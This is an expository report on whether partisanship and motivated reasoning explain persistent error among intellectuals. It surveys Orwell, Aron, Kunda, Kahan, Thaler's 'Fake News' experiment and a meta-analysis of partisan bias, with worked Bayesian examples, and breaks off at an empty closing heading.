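# Partisanship and motivated reasoning as causes of persistent error among intellectuals: how well the evidence supports the claim

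## What does the claim say, and what are the rival explanations?

Scholars, analysts and commentators sometimes stay wrong for years about questions on which good evidence exists. A common explanation is partisanship, in which wanting their side to be right distorts how they read the evidence. Psychologists use the term motivated reasoning for the general process of handling evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants to reach. Essayists accused intellectuals of this in the 1940s and 1950s, well before psychologists had a detailed account of how a wish could change a belief. Most experiments since then have used students and members of the public, so applying their results to intellectuals requires further argument.

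This report defines an intellectual as a person whose work is to produce or judge ideas for others. In *The Opium of the Intellectuals* (1957; first published in French in 1955), the French sociologist Raymond Aron divided non-manual workers into scribes, experts and men of letters. The report's definition includes the experts and men of letters but not the scribes. The historian Riccardo Bavaj (2008), in *Ideologierausch und Realitätsblindheit*, a reassessment of Aron's book, pointed out that Aron sometimes uses "the intellectuals" to mean only the radical left and sometimes to mean people of any politics. This matters because if the word covers only people whose politics the critic already thinks mistaken, the claim is true by definition.

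Persistent error means continuing to be wrong in the same direction after evidence against one's view has arrived. A single missed forecast does not count, however bad. Neither does a disagreement about values, since no outcome or measurement could show either party to be wrong.

With those terms fixed, the claim has three parts:

1. Intellectuals have directional motives, that is, wishes to reach a particular conclusion as opposed to an accurate one.
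2. These motives bias their judgement of evidence.
3. The bias accounts for the errors that last.

Each part can be false even if the ones before it are true. A sociologist may care a lot about who wins the next election and still referee papers evenly. Or she may mark down papers she dislikes, while the mistaken belief in her field survives for another reason, such as an old dataset that nobody has replaced. The third part is the most demanding because it is about both causes and amounts. It implies that the error would have shrunk or disappeared if the person had not cared which side won, and that other causes would not have sustained it anyway.

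### Orwell and Aron

The English writer George Orwell (1945), in *Notes on Nationalism*, made the charge in something close to its present form. He used "nationalism" broadly, for the habit of identifying oneself with a nation, church, class or cause and caring above all whether it was winning. It could also be purely negative, a hatred without any loyalty. Nationalists in this sense start from the conclusion. Asked which ally had done most to defeat Germany, they would first decide for Russia, Britain or America and only then look for arguments.

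Orwell thought the habit was more common among the English intelligentsia than among ordinary people, and that it had made them worse judges of the Second World War. He said the average left-wing intellectual believed that Britain had lost the war in 1940, that the Germans would overrun Egypt in 1942 and that the bombing of Germany was achieving nothing. He thought their hatred of the British ruling class kept them from accepting that British plans might work.

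He offered no counts, chose his own examples, and inferred the motive from the mistake. Some of the examples fit other explanations just as well. When Hitler invaded Russia, officials at the Ministry of Information warned that Russia might collapse within six weeks, but poor intelligence about the Red Army could have produced that warning without any wishful thinking.

Orwell's *London Letter* (1945), written for the American magazine Partisan Review, is better evidence in one respect, because in it he examined his own record. He admitted to having been "grossly wrong" until at least the end of 1942. His main mistake, he wrote, was to assume that the war and a socialist revolution in Britain were inseparable. He said he had assumed this because he was ashamed of British class distinctions and wanted to think they would not return. He had judged military matters better than the left-wing intellectuals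 around him, which he attributed to not wanting Britain to lose. He recalled a Communist colleague who offered to bet anything that Rommel, the German commander in North Africa, would be in Cairo in a month, and he thought the offer showed what the colleague hoped would happen.

But Orwell had hopes about Egypt too, for the opposite result. He conceded in the same letter that people can be fairly good prophets when their wishes are realisable. If so, his correct prediction about Egypt is weak evidence that he reasoned well, and a partisan whose side keeps winning will look like a sound analyst. The letter also offers an explanation of how errors last. Orwell complained that most people whose predictions fail simply claim to have been right and "squeeze the facts accordingly".

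Aron asked a narrower question, which was why Parisian intellectuals who judged the democracies harshly would excuse far worse from a regime that professed the right doctrine. Part of his answer was that Marxism appealed to them as a substitute religion, which is an explanation by motive. But as Bavaj notes, Aron could only speculate about why the French in particular were so susceptible, and he suggested a longing for a universal idea and wounded national pride.

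The other part of his answer is "doctrinairism", by which he meant giving universal value to a particular doctrine. Aron (1956) described it in *Fanaticism, Prudence, and Faith*, a reply to his critics. His examples included the insistence that the Gold Coast must hold elections by British or French procedures, whatever its circumstances, and Marx's assumption that all forms of alienation have a single origin, so that ending the economic form would end the rest. He found the same fault in classical liberals who predicted imminent servitude whenever the state interfered with prices. These mistakes have little to do with wishes, and a person can make any of them in complete good faith. Aron therefore supplied both a version of the partisan claim and one of its strongest rivals, but he did not try to measure how much of the error each explained.

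### Kunda's account of the mechanism

Neither writer explained how wanting something to be true could make an intelligent person believe it. In the 1970s, critics in psychology argued that no experiment had shown this effect, since people might reach flattering conclusions merely because those conclusions fitted what they already believed. The psychologist Ziva Kunda answered them in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which reviewed the experiments and proposed a mechanism.

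Motivated reasoning begins with a directional goal, which for Kunda could be any wish about the outcome of the reasoning. She suggested that the wish may do no more than lead people to ask whether the conclusion they want is true. People testing an idea tend to look for instances that fit it, whether or not they want it to be true, so asking the question that way already biases the search toward the desired conclusion.

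The person then searches memory selectively. In one experiment, researchers led some participants to think introversion was desirable and others to think extraversion was. Those led to value introversion recalled more introverted episodes from their own lives, and recalled them sooner. People also build new beliefs to support the conclusion. In another study, participants watched a man get a perfect score at history trivia. Those who expected to play against him rated his ability lower than those who expected to play alongside him. They also judged the average student to be better at the game and luck to matter more, both of which would make a perfect score less impressive.

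Motivated reasoning can also involve uneven standards for evidence. Kunda and a colleague gave people a detailed report of a study linking caffeine to the progress of a disease. Readers with a reason to dislike the result, such as heavy coffee drinkers who read that caffeine made the disease worse, listed fewer strengths in the method and rated all its parts as less sound, though they could still tell the stronger parts from the weaker ones.

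The last element limits all the others. People want to think they are objective, so they look for a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they give up the conclusion if they can't find one. Extraverts who had learned to value introversion saw themselves as slightly less extraverted, but still as extraverts. People who expected to compete against the trivia player still rated him above average. People have only an "illusion of objectivity" because they don't notice that a different wish would have brought different facts to mind.

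Kunda called the evidence "mostly indirect". It has strengthened unevenly in the thirty-five years since. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, report that the effect on memory is small on average and varies a great deal between studies, perhaps because remembering an unwelcome fact helps people argue against it. On average, people prefer to read what suits them, and one study found a similar preference in the diagnostic reasoning of clinical psychologists. The clearest evidence concerns how unevenly people judge new information.

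The limit seems to hold in politics as well. Onishi (2026), in *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, used a British survey that was under way when a video from the Partygate scandal unexpectedly came out. The scandal was over parties held in government buildings during the pandemic lockdowns. Even supporters of the governing party rated the government lower after the video came out. The misconduct and the responsibility for it were both clear, which left supporters little basis for defending the government.

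This limit could constrain intellectuals either less or more than other people. They build justifications for a living, so they may take longer to run out of them. But they and their critics also know the standard objections to a bad argument. Kunda guessed that when people want to reach a particular conclusion, a strong wish to be accurate might sometimes make their bias worse, because they put the extra effort into a better defence of that conclusion. At the time nobody had seriously tested the idea.

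### Other ways to stay wrong

Persistent error has at least four possible explanations other than a partisan motive. One is noise, meaning scatter, with no common direction, in judgements that should agree. Noise can explain a person's errors all leaning one way if that person was singled out because of those errors. Suppose 1,000 economists forecast inflation for ten years, and each forecast is as likely to be too high as too low. By luck alone, about one economist will be too high in all ten years, and about one will be too low in all ten. Someone looking for a stubborn pessimist could pick out the one who was always too high and mistake luck for bias.

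Another rival explanation is an honestly held but mistaken theory, as in Aron's doctrinairism. Such a theory produces errors in a consistent direction, and it can last a long time because a single event seldom confirms or refutes a general theory. People who hold one sincerely should behave differently from partisans when the theory conflicts with their side's position. For example, we would expect an economist who sincerely thinks that price controls always cause shortages to say so even about controls her own party introduces.

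People also stay wrong because they get no feedback that would correct them. Orwell remarked in the *London Letter* that nobody he knew of could calculate the war's casualties to within ten million. When outcomes come late or can be interpreted in several ways, a careful person with no political preference may keep a false belief for decades. Lack of feedback may also work together with motive, since ambiguous evidence is easier to interpret as one wishes. Orwell made this connection when he wrote that general uncertainty about events made it easier to cling to "lunatic beliefs". If an error requires both motive and lack of feedback, neither can be singled out as the cause, though it still makes sense to ask which would be easier to change.

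Finally, the person may not believe what he says. Orwell wrote that political and military commentators, like astrologers, can survive almost any mistake because their followers don't come to them for an appraisal of the facts. A columnist with such readers has a reason to keep repeating a claim he no longer believes. There is some evidence that ordinary survey respondents do something similar. *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, by the legal scholar Dan Kahan (2016), discusses experiments in which partisans gave less polarised answers to factual questions when they were paid for correct ones. One team of researchers concluded from its experiment that the gap in beliefs between the parties may be partly an illusion, because people enjoy giving answers that favour their party.

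Kahan disagrees and regards the unpaid answers as the real beliefs, because outside the laboratory nobody pays citizens for accuracy, while their friends and allies judge them by what they profess. Loyalty brings a more direct reward to a commentator whose income depends on an audience. That reward is a motive for what the commentator says, whereas the second part of the claim is about judgement.

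### Bayes' rule, the Brier score and the error equation

To say that somebody has moved too little after seeing evidence, one needs a standard for how far they should have moved. Bayes' rule supplies it. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a person gives a claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

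Suppose an economist is 80 percent sure that a certain rise in the minimum wage causes job losses, which puts her odds at 4 to 1. A study then finds no job losses. That result is four times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1/4 and her odds should drop to 1 to 1, or 50 percent. Two more independent studies with the same result and likelihood ratio should lower them to 1 to 16, or about 6 percent.

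Suppose a partisan starts from the same 80 percent but finds fault with each study once he has seen its result, and so treats it as having a ratio of 0.8. After three studies he is still about 67 percent sure. This example puts numbers on the uneven grading that Kunda describes. Kahan similarly defines politically motivated reasoning as giving evidence a weight that depends on one's political predispositions, when it should depend only on what the evidence shows.

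A third economist has no political stake but trusts her theory so much that she starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in its favor. She weighs all three studies correctly and still ends at about 16 to 1, or 94 percent, which is further from the truth than the partisan. A stubborn belief therefore doesn't prove that someone has a motive for holding it. Telling motivated reasoning from strong prior belief is even harder because people usually want their existing beliefs to be true.

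Forecasts are simpler to check, because one can wait for the outcome. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared difference between a probability forecast and the outcome, averaged over forecasts. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Suppose a commentator gives his party a 90 percent chance in each of ten contests and it wins six. His score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10, or 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by saying 50 percent every time. The score does not show which party he favored, since a commentator who gave the other party a 90 percent chance in ten similar contests, and saw it win six, would also score 0.33.

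The direction comes from a different calculation, which applies to estimates of a quantity:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias here is the average error, and variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean. Suppose three analysts forecast growth of 3, 4 and 5 percent and the true figure is 2. Their errors are 1, 2 and 3, so the average squared error is 14/3, or 4.67. The bias is 2, and its square is 4. The forecasts lie 1, 0 and 1 away from their mean of 4, so the variance is 2/3, or 0.67. The squared bias and the variance add up to the average squared error. Correcting the analysts' shared optimism would therefore reduce that error by 4, compared with only 0.67 if they all agreed on 4 percent.

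Bias in this equation is any lean, whatever its cause, so a shared bad theory or dataset produces it as readily as a shared wish does. Opposite partisan leans can also cancel out in the bias term. If an analyst on the left forecasts 0 and an analyst on the right forecasts 4 when the truth is 2, the average error is zero and the mean squared error of 4 is all variance. To find partisan bias, one has to calculate each side's average error separately.

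## How can motivated reasoning be told apart from honest disagreement?

When a forecaster's errors lean one way, the errors alone do not show why. Psychologists have tried to detect motivated reasoning at an earlier stage, when a person is judging how good a piece of evidence is. In most of their experiments, people on opposite sides of a question grade the same evidence, and the two sides usually grade it differently. Two people who want only the truth would also do this if they began with different opinions, so the difference does not prove a motive, though researchers have often treated it as proof.

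### The classic experiments

The best known of these experiments is *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, published by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper in 1979. They recruited students who supported capital punishment and thought it deterred murder, and an equal number who opposed it and doubted that it did. Each student read about two studies, both invented by the researchers, one with results supporting deterrence and one with results against it. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers swapped the results so that the before-and-after comparison supported deterrence for half the students and contradicted it for the other half.

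Students on both sides of the capital punishment debate rated the study that agreed with them as better conducted and more convincing, whichever method it had used. Reading both studies apparently drove the two sides further apart, as supporters reported becoming more favourable to capital punishment and opponents more hostile to it.

Charles Taber and Milton Lodge extended the finding in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), using arguments about gun control and affirmative action. They told students to set their feelings aside and be fair, but the students still rated arguments for their own side as stronger. The students also spent longer on the opposing arguments, mostly thinking of objections to them. When they could choose what to read, knowing only which organisation had supplied each argument, they tended to choose arguments from organisations on their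 own side.

Kahan wanted a test to separate the effect of political loyalty from confirmation bias, which he defines as weighing new evidence by how well it fits what one already believes. The two are easy to confuse because a person's loyalties have usually shaped their existing beliefs. He also objected to experiments that showed only that people kept their opinions after reading contrary evidence. A strong prior can produce that result without any bias, as it did for the economist who started at 1,000 to 1. Someone who has heard the arguments about the death penalty for years may already have taken them into account.

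Dan Kahan's method keeps the evidence the same and changes the conclusion. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), he, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman asked participants whether a fictional scientist was an expert. His excellent credentials were the same for everyone, but some participants read that he considered dangerous, human-caused climate change to be well established, while others read that he thought the evidence inconclusive. People whose cultural outlook usually goes with concern about the climate were much more likely to call him an expert when he shared that concern. People with the opposite outlook were more likely to do so when he did not.

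Researchers can do the same with a study by keeping its sample and procedure fixed and changing only the result. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) calls this "Outcome Switching" and describes it as one of the two standard designs in the field. In the other, the experimenter keeps the information fixed and changes which party endorses it.

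### Why an unbiased reader could give the same answers

An adult who steps on a bathroom scale and sees a reading of 20 kilos will conclude that the scale is broken. That isn't motivated reasoning, because what she already knows about her weight is good evidence about the scale. Similarly, someone who already has good evidence for a view can reasonably doubt a study that contradicts it.

Suppose two readers disagree about a claim, such as that the death penalty deters murder. One gives it a probability of 80 percent and the other gives it 20 percent, but neither cares whether it is true. A new study of the claim is equally likely to be reliable, with a 90 percent chance of getting the right result, or worthless, with a result no better than a coin flip. The study's result comes out against the claim.

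A reliable study can produce a result against H in two ways. Either H is true and the study is in error, or H is false and the study is right. For the reader who starts at 80 percent, those probabilities are 0.8 × 0.1 and 0.2 × 0.9, which add up to 0.26. A worthless study would produce the same result half the time. Bayes' rule then gives the following:

| | Prior for H: 80% | Prior for H: 20% |
|---|---|---|
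| Chance of this result if the study is reliable | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Chance of this result if the study is worthless | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability that the study is reliable | 0.26 / 0.76 = 34% | 0.74 / 1.24 = 60% |
| Probability of H afterwards | 63% | 10% |

The readers now differ by 26 points over whether the study is good. If it had favoured H, their ratings would have been reversed. An experimenter using Kahan's method would see each reader rate the study higher when it agreed with them and lower when it did not, which is the pattern the experimenter is looking for.

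Yet both readers have learned from the study and given its result the same weight. The chance of a result against H is 0.3 if H is true and 0.7 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 3/7 for both. Two people can therefore disagree about a study's quality and still agree on the factor by which its result should change anyone's odds on H.

The first reader would make a mistake if she lowered her rating of the study to 34 percent because of her prior and then used that lower rating to decide how much the result should count. She would be using her prior twice, and would end up at about 70 percent instead of 63. This is a mild case of what Kahan calls confirmation bias. He points out that people who let their priors partly determine the weight of evidence will still approach the truth, but more slowly. A reader's rating of the study's quality cannot show whether she has made this mistake.

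The growing disagreement in the capital punishment experiment is harder to explain this way. In the example, a second study with the opposite result would return both readers exactly to where they began. More complicated Bayesian models do allow people's views to move apart. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, mention a listener who overhears advice meant for somebody else. If she thinks the speaker is well informed but has interests opposed to hers, she has good reason to do the opposite. That could explain why a Republican might react against a Democrat's message on the climate, but it is a strained explanation for students reading two anonymous studies. However, the students' shift toward the extremes was self-reported, and people may not judge such changes well.

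### The observational equivalence problem

Jonathan Koehler raised this difficulty in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993). He asked science graduate students, and practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy, to judge research reports. They rated reports that agreed with their beliefs as better, and the gap was wider for overall quality than for specific matters such as whether the randomisation was adequate. This was an early demonstration of the effect in experts, but Koehler also showed that a Bayesian analysis could justify much of it, though he had reservations about asking scientists to judge evidence that way.

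Druckman and McGrath named this difficulty the "observational equivalence problem", the term political scientists now use. Two processes are observationally equivalent when they produce the same data. They argue that to demonstrate a directional motive, a researcher has to show both that a person has a directional goal and that the person handles information in a way that serves it. They found little research on climate opinion that showed both. In one experiment, a message about the scientific consensus on climate change raised belief in human-caused warming among Democrats and among Republicans who knew little about politics, but it did not change the beliefs of politically knowledgeable Republicans. That group may have rejected the message because they disliked it or because they honestly distrusted climate scientists, and the data fit both explanations.

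How to correct the error depends on which explanation is right. If the knowledgeable Republicans are protecting a conclusion, better evidence will not help much until something changes what they want. If they distrust the source, evidence from a source they trust might persuade them. An honest wish for accuracy would not guarantee a correct belief either. Druckman and McGrath cite an experiment in which a video promoting a climate conspiracy theory made both liberals and conservatives less likely to believe in the scientific consensus. The viewers' beliefs became less accurate without any sign of partisan bias.

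Tappin and colleagues make the same objection in terms of experimental design. A randomised experiment isolates a cause only if the random assignment changes nothing else that affects the outcome. Switching a study's conclusion changes both how much the reader will like it and how plausible the reader will find it. Switching the party that endorses a policy creates a similar problem, because people reasonably treat their own party's support as information about whether they would approve of the policy. Random assignment therefore cannot separate the effect of what people want to be true from the effect of what they already believe.

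Andrew Little, a political scientist at Berkeley, gave the problem a formal treatment in *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning From Bayesian Updating* (2025). Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, restate the central result. People who think a claim very likely because they want it to be true respond to new information much as people do who think it very likely because of real earlier evidence. A simple version of the argument needs only the odds form of Bayes' rule. Suppose a wish multiplies the odds that a person gives a claim by some fixed number w. Then:

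stated odds before the evidence = prior odds × w

stated odds after the evidence = prior odds × w × likelihood ratio

Dividing the second line by the first cancels w and leaves the likelihood ratio. If wishful thinking has turned a person's odds from 1 to 1 into 4 to 1, she will react to every later study exactly as an honest reader who started at 4 to 1 would. Like that reader, she will give the study in the example a 34 percent chance of being reliable. An experimenter who measures her beliefs before and after a study will find that she follows Bayes' rule perfectly, even though her odds are four times what they should be.

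This result means that uneven grading of evidence does not prove that a motive is at work, and perfectly even updating does not rule one out. The result also applies to Orwell's method of inferring the motive from the mistake. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan warns that claims of motivated reasoning become circular unless someone identifies the mechanism. Otherwise, the only evidence that a person believed something because it was useful is that the belief was useful.

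Kahan suggests separating motivated reasoning from honest disagreement by looking at new issues, on which people have no real priors but may still have loyalties. A partisan split on such an issue would point to loyalty. But few issues are completely new. Someone who has never thought about nanotechnology may have firm views on whether industry can be trusted with new products, and those views are priors too.

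Another approach is to measure wishes and beliefs separately. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Jared Celniker and Peter Ditto asked participants whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. The participants then judged the method of a fictitious study, and only some of them knew its result. Both the wish and the belief contributed to the bias in their judgements. Hiding the result shows how people judge a method when the result can't influence them. But the two measures may not be independent, since a person may say that a policy works because she supports it, or support it because she thinks it works.

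There is also disagreement about how an unbiased reader should treat opposing evidence. On one view, a person whose opinions rest on good reasons can reasonably expect evidence against them to contain more flaws. On another, a study's result should not affect how its method is judged. *What Does It Mean to be Biased* (Hahn and Harris, 2014) discusses cases in which an experimenter's intuition about the right answer differs from what Bayes' rule requires. Taber and Lodge themselves conceded that experiments might be unable to draw the line between "rational skepticism and irrational bias".

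Motivated reasoning is easier to tell apart from honest disagreement when the strength of the evidence is known. In *Learning Together Slowly*, for instance, Hill (2017) set out to measure every quantity in Bayes' rule for people learning political facts, and described them as "cautious Bayesians". In experiments of this kind, people generally revise their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough. This makes it hard to detect any additional effect of wanting a particular answer. Other experiments compared people's reactions to good and bad news about themselves or their prospects. In some of these, people gave more weight to the good news, but in others they did not.

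### Thaler's empty messages

Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that only an experiment that changes the motive itself can settle the question, and that nobody has yet done this cleanly. An alternative is to find information from which an honest reader would conclude nothing, whatever her prior beliefs. Any consistent reaction must then come from something other than the evidence. The economist Michael Thaler built an experiment on this idea.

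Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, asked Americans factual questions with numerical answers. One question told them that the rate of murder and manslaughter had been 54 per million in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the rate in 2016. (It was 53.) Thaler expected Republicans to want a high answer and Democrats a low one. For each question the experiment had three steps:

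1. The participant gave her median, the number that she thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below.
2. She received a message that the answer was greater than her guess, or a message that it was less. It came at random from one of two sources. "True News" was always right and "Fake News" was always wrong, and she did not know which had sent it.
3. She estimated the probability that the message came from True News, on a scale from 0 to 10 out of 10.

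Participants earned points for accuracy at each stage, which raised their chance of a 10-dollar bonus. Scoring in step 3 penalised squared error, as the Brier score does, so participants did best by reporting what they really believed.

Suppose a participant's median estimate of the murder rate is 60, meaning she thinks the rate is equally likely to be above or below 60. She is then told that the answer is greater than 60. True News sends that message only if the rate is above 60, and Fake News sends it only if the rate is below 60. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.5 / 0.5, or 1, and the message should not change her trust in the source. The same is true of the opposite message.

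This argument holds whatever the person's politics. A Republican whose median is 80 and a Democrat whose median is 45 each receive a message about their own number, and each should learn nothing about the source. Thaler's design builds each person's prior into the message, so priors can't confound the result as they did in older designs. The design also excludes some errors that have nothing to do with wishes. A person who always gives evidence too little or too much weight still learns nothing about the source, because the likelihood ratio is 1 and any multiple of its logarithm is zero. Someone who puts too much weight on her initial trust in the source will do so equally for both messages.

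Thaler's model adds one term to Bayes' rule. Written in logarithms, so that the parts add up, it is:

log odds that the source is true = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio + φ × (m₁ − m₂)

Here m₁ is how much the participant wants the message to be true, m₂ is how much she wants it to be false, and φ is her susceptibility to motivated reasoning. If φ is zero, the formula reduces to Bayes' rule. If φ is greater than zero, she behaves as if she had received extra evidence for what she wants. Since the log likelihood ratio is zero in this experiment, any difference in trust between welcome and unwelcome messages must come from the last term.

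Nobody has a political interest in whether a particular message came from True News. People want to believe something about the murder rate, and they adjust their belief about the source to fit. Little, in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, describes a general pattern in which people distort beliefs they don't care about to keep them consistent with the ones they do. Scholars could distort their opinions of other people's methods in the same way.

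Thaler ran the experiment in June 2018 on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Of the 1,300 people who finished, 987 passed the attention and comprehension checks, and he excluded the 90 who rated the two parties equally from most analyses. The remaining participants trusted messages that suited their party 9.1 percentage points more than messages that did not (standard error 0.6), and the gap was wider among stronger partisans. Trust in messages on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between, so participants overtrusted welcome messages and undertrusted unwelcome ones. Thaler found the effect on eight of the nine political topics individually. A preregistered replication a year later, with new participants and some new questions, confirmed the main results.

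Another finding, more directly relevant to persistent error, is that participants trusted Fake News more than True News by 6 points on political topics, but not on neutral ones. Fake News was designed to always tell people that the answer lay further in the direction of their existing mistake. If someone's guess of 70 for a murder rate was too high, it told her that the answer was higher still. Thaler's explanation is that people's current errors partly reflect what they wanted to believe in the past, so they often welcome a message that adds to the error.

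Thaler also considered explanations for the result other than motivated reasoning. Participants might not have understood what a median is, but the effect was about the same among those whose guess lay exactly halfway between their upper and lower bounds. Some may have thought that Fake News sent random messages, but that would not change any of the predictions. Others may have answered in support of their party without believing what they said. Half the participants could revise their guess after reading the message, and they were more likely to follow the message when it favored their party. Thaler argues that people who were only showing support would already have done so in their first guess and would have no reason to change it. That argument is reasonable, though a strong partisan might have used the second guess to show support again.

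It is harder to exclude the possibility that participants first gave a hasty guess that was less partisan than their real opinion, then thought again when they saw the second screen. In that case, a perfect Bayesian would produce the same gap. Thaler found no direct sign of this. Participants spent about 14.6 seconds on the screen when the message was welcome and 14.8 seconds when it was not. It would also be odd for hasty guesses to lean away from a person's own party on so many topics.

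### How much does an empty message count?

If people start with 50 percent trust in the source, a gap of 9 points means that a welcome message raises their trust to about 54.5 percent and an unwelcome one lowers it to about 45.5 percent. Odds of 54.5 to 45.5 are 1.2 to 1, so participants were treating a message with a likelihood ratio of 1 as though it had a ratio of about 1.2. Their average trust was actually 57.4 percent, which puts the two averages nearer to 62 and 53 percent, but those figures also give a ratio of about 1.2.

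Someone who gives a welcome message a 54.5 percent chance of being true now thinks the answer she wants is 54.5 percent likely. She reaches the same figure if she gives an unwelcome message a 45.5 percent chance of being true. Either way, the odds she gives to the answer she prefers go up by a factor of 1.2.

This distortion is small compared with the effect of good evidence. The confidence of the economist who correctly weighed the minimum-wage studies dropped to 50 percent after the first and to about 6 percent after the third. If her politics had multiplied the odds by 1.2 each time, her confidence would have dropped to 54.5 percent and then to about 10. A partisan motive of this size would delay her a little, but it would not keep her wrong. Thaler similarly concludes from the model that precise information should bring motivated reasoners closer together. Onishi's finding that clear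 proof of misconduct moved even the governing party's supporters fits that prediction.

Motivated reasoning could have a larger effect when evidence is weak. If ten ambiguous news items each multiplied the odds a person gives a claim by the same 1.2, someone who began at 50 percent would end at 86 percent without having learned anything. Whether these pushes accumulate is unknown, because Thaler sent only one message on each question. The answer matters a lot for the claim about intellectuals, because a commentator who follows politics every day sees many ambiguous items and very few decisive ones.

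Thaler gives one indication of how much of people's existing disagreement the motive might explain. Differences in how participants treated the two parties' messages accounted for 13 percent of the variation in how far their original guesses leaned toward one party. Age, gender, race, education, income, religion and the politics of their home state together accounted for 7 percent. The 13 percent is a correlation, so the motive may have shaped the guesses or merely accompanied them. Even if the motive caused all of that 13 percent, most of the variation has other sources.

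### What the design leaves out

Thaler's result is good evidence that wanting a particular answer can change how people treat information, which the classic experiments could not establish. But it relies on a kind of information that hardly exists outside the experiment, since newspapers and journals do not tell readers that the truth lies above or below their personal median. Little and Nunnari make this point about artificial signals in general, and their own experiments use real arguments about ballot propositions and vary the order in which people see them.

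Real evidence has content, so a reader who dislikes it can look for an actual flaw. This leaves more room for motivated reasoning than a one-line message does, but it also gives the facts more chance to constrain that reasoning. The figure of 1.2 could therefore be too low or too high for somebody reading a journal article, and the experiment doesn't show which.

Thaler's design also detects only motives that distort how people handle new information. If a person's median is too high because she has long wanted the answer to be high, the message is still as uninformative for her as for anyone else, so she will treat both messages alike and look unbiased. A scholar who chose a side at twenty and has weighed the evidence evenly ever since would pass the test, even though a partisan motive was the original source of the error.

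Motivated reasoning may also affect which theory an intellectual chooses. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants face several models that explain the same information but imply different conclusions. A strict Bayesian averages the models' conclusions, giving more weight to models that fit better. Among participants who reasoned this way, motivated reasoning changed both the weight they gave each model and the conclusion they drew from it. Other people pick a single model, and what they want to believe can make them switch to another. This makes it harder to separate partisan motive from honest theory as explanations of error, because a person may sincerely apply a theory that she adopted for its welcome conclusions.

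The participants were online workers who answered 14 questions for $3 and a chance at $10 more. They had no reputation to protect, had never defended their guesses in public, and saw the correct answers a few minutes later. An academic or columnist may have spent years on a question and may lose readers, colleagues or income by changing her mind. She may also know far more about the subject and face critics who will punish a careless argument.

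## How strong is partisan bias in the general public?

We can't say whether experts are more or less biased than other people without knowing how biased other people are. To measure this, Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, combined 51 American experiments, with 18,815 participants in total. They also surveyed 951 visitors to the website YourMorals. Democrats and Republicans each thought the average member of the other party was much more biased than the average member of their own.

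### What the experiments found

To qualify, an experiment had to present information in two nearly identical versions, one that suited people's politics and one that did not, and ask what they thought of that information, such as how sound a study was or whether a president had acted properly. Ditto and colleagues left out experiments that recorded only people's general opinion on the issue afterwards, because someone with strong prior beliefs can keep most of her opinion without being biased. They also left out Taber and Lodge's experiment, since its arguments for the two sides differed in substance. Experimenters changed the content of the information in 24 of the studies and its source in the other 27, for instance by varying which party supported a welfare policy.

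Few of the original researchers had set out to compare liberals with conservatives, and only 11 of the 48 qualifying articles reported enough data to do so. Ditto and colleagues asked the researchers behind the other 37 for the missing data, and dropped ten articles for which they could not get it.

Each result is a correlation, r, which measures how closely people's ratings follow whether the information suits their side. It is 0 if that makes no difference and 1 if it determines the ratings completely. The average was .245. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance it accounts for, so whether the information suited their side accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in people's ratings. The other 94 percent came from everything else on which people differ, such as how generously they grade.

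To see how large 6 percent is, suppose readers grade a study out of 100, and the grades of people who read the same version have a standard deviation of 20. A correlation of .245 then means that readers who like the result grade the study about 10 points higher than other readers do, say 55 against 45. Each group's average is 5 points from the overall average of 50. This adds 25 (5²) to the variance of 400 (20²) within each group, and 25 is about 6 percent of the total, 425. If the grades follow a bell curve and we pick one reader from each group at random, the one who likes the result will give the higher grade about 64 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no bias.

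| | Average r | Share of variance | Gap in the grading example |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 51 studies | .245 | 6.0% | 10.1 points |
| Liberals | .235 | 5.5% | 9.7 points |
| Conservatives | .255 | 6.5% | 10.5 points |
| 42 published studies | .266 | 7.1% | 11.0 points |
| 9 unpublished studies | .139 | 1.9% | 5.6 points |

The unpublished studies found a bias about half as large as the published ones. A standard statistical check showed no sign that weak results were missing, but the true average could still be somewhat below .245.

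The effect also varied widely. Ditto and colleagues estimate that 95 percent of true effects are correlations between .003, which is practically nothing, and .486, which would account for nearly a quarter of the variance. They could not explain this variation. The bias was about as strong for scientific information as for other kinds, and nationally representative samples showed at least as much of it as students did. Lord, Ross and Lepper's capital punishment experiment, the best-known demonstration of partisan bias, produced one of the most extreme results, a correlation of .643 with only 48 students.

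Two of the samples were of public officials. The correlation was .199 among 88 bureaucrats and .389 among 30 mayors. Neither figure clearly differs from the public's, but a large difference could easily go undetected in samples this small.

### Baron and Jost's objections

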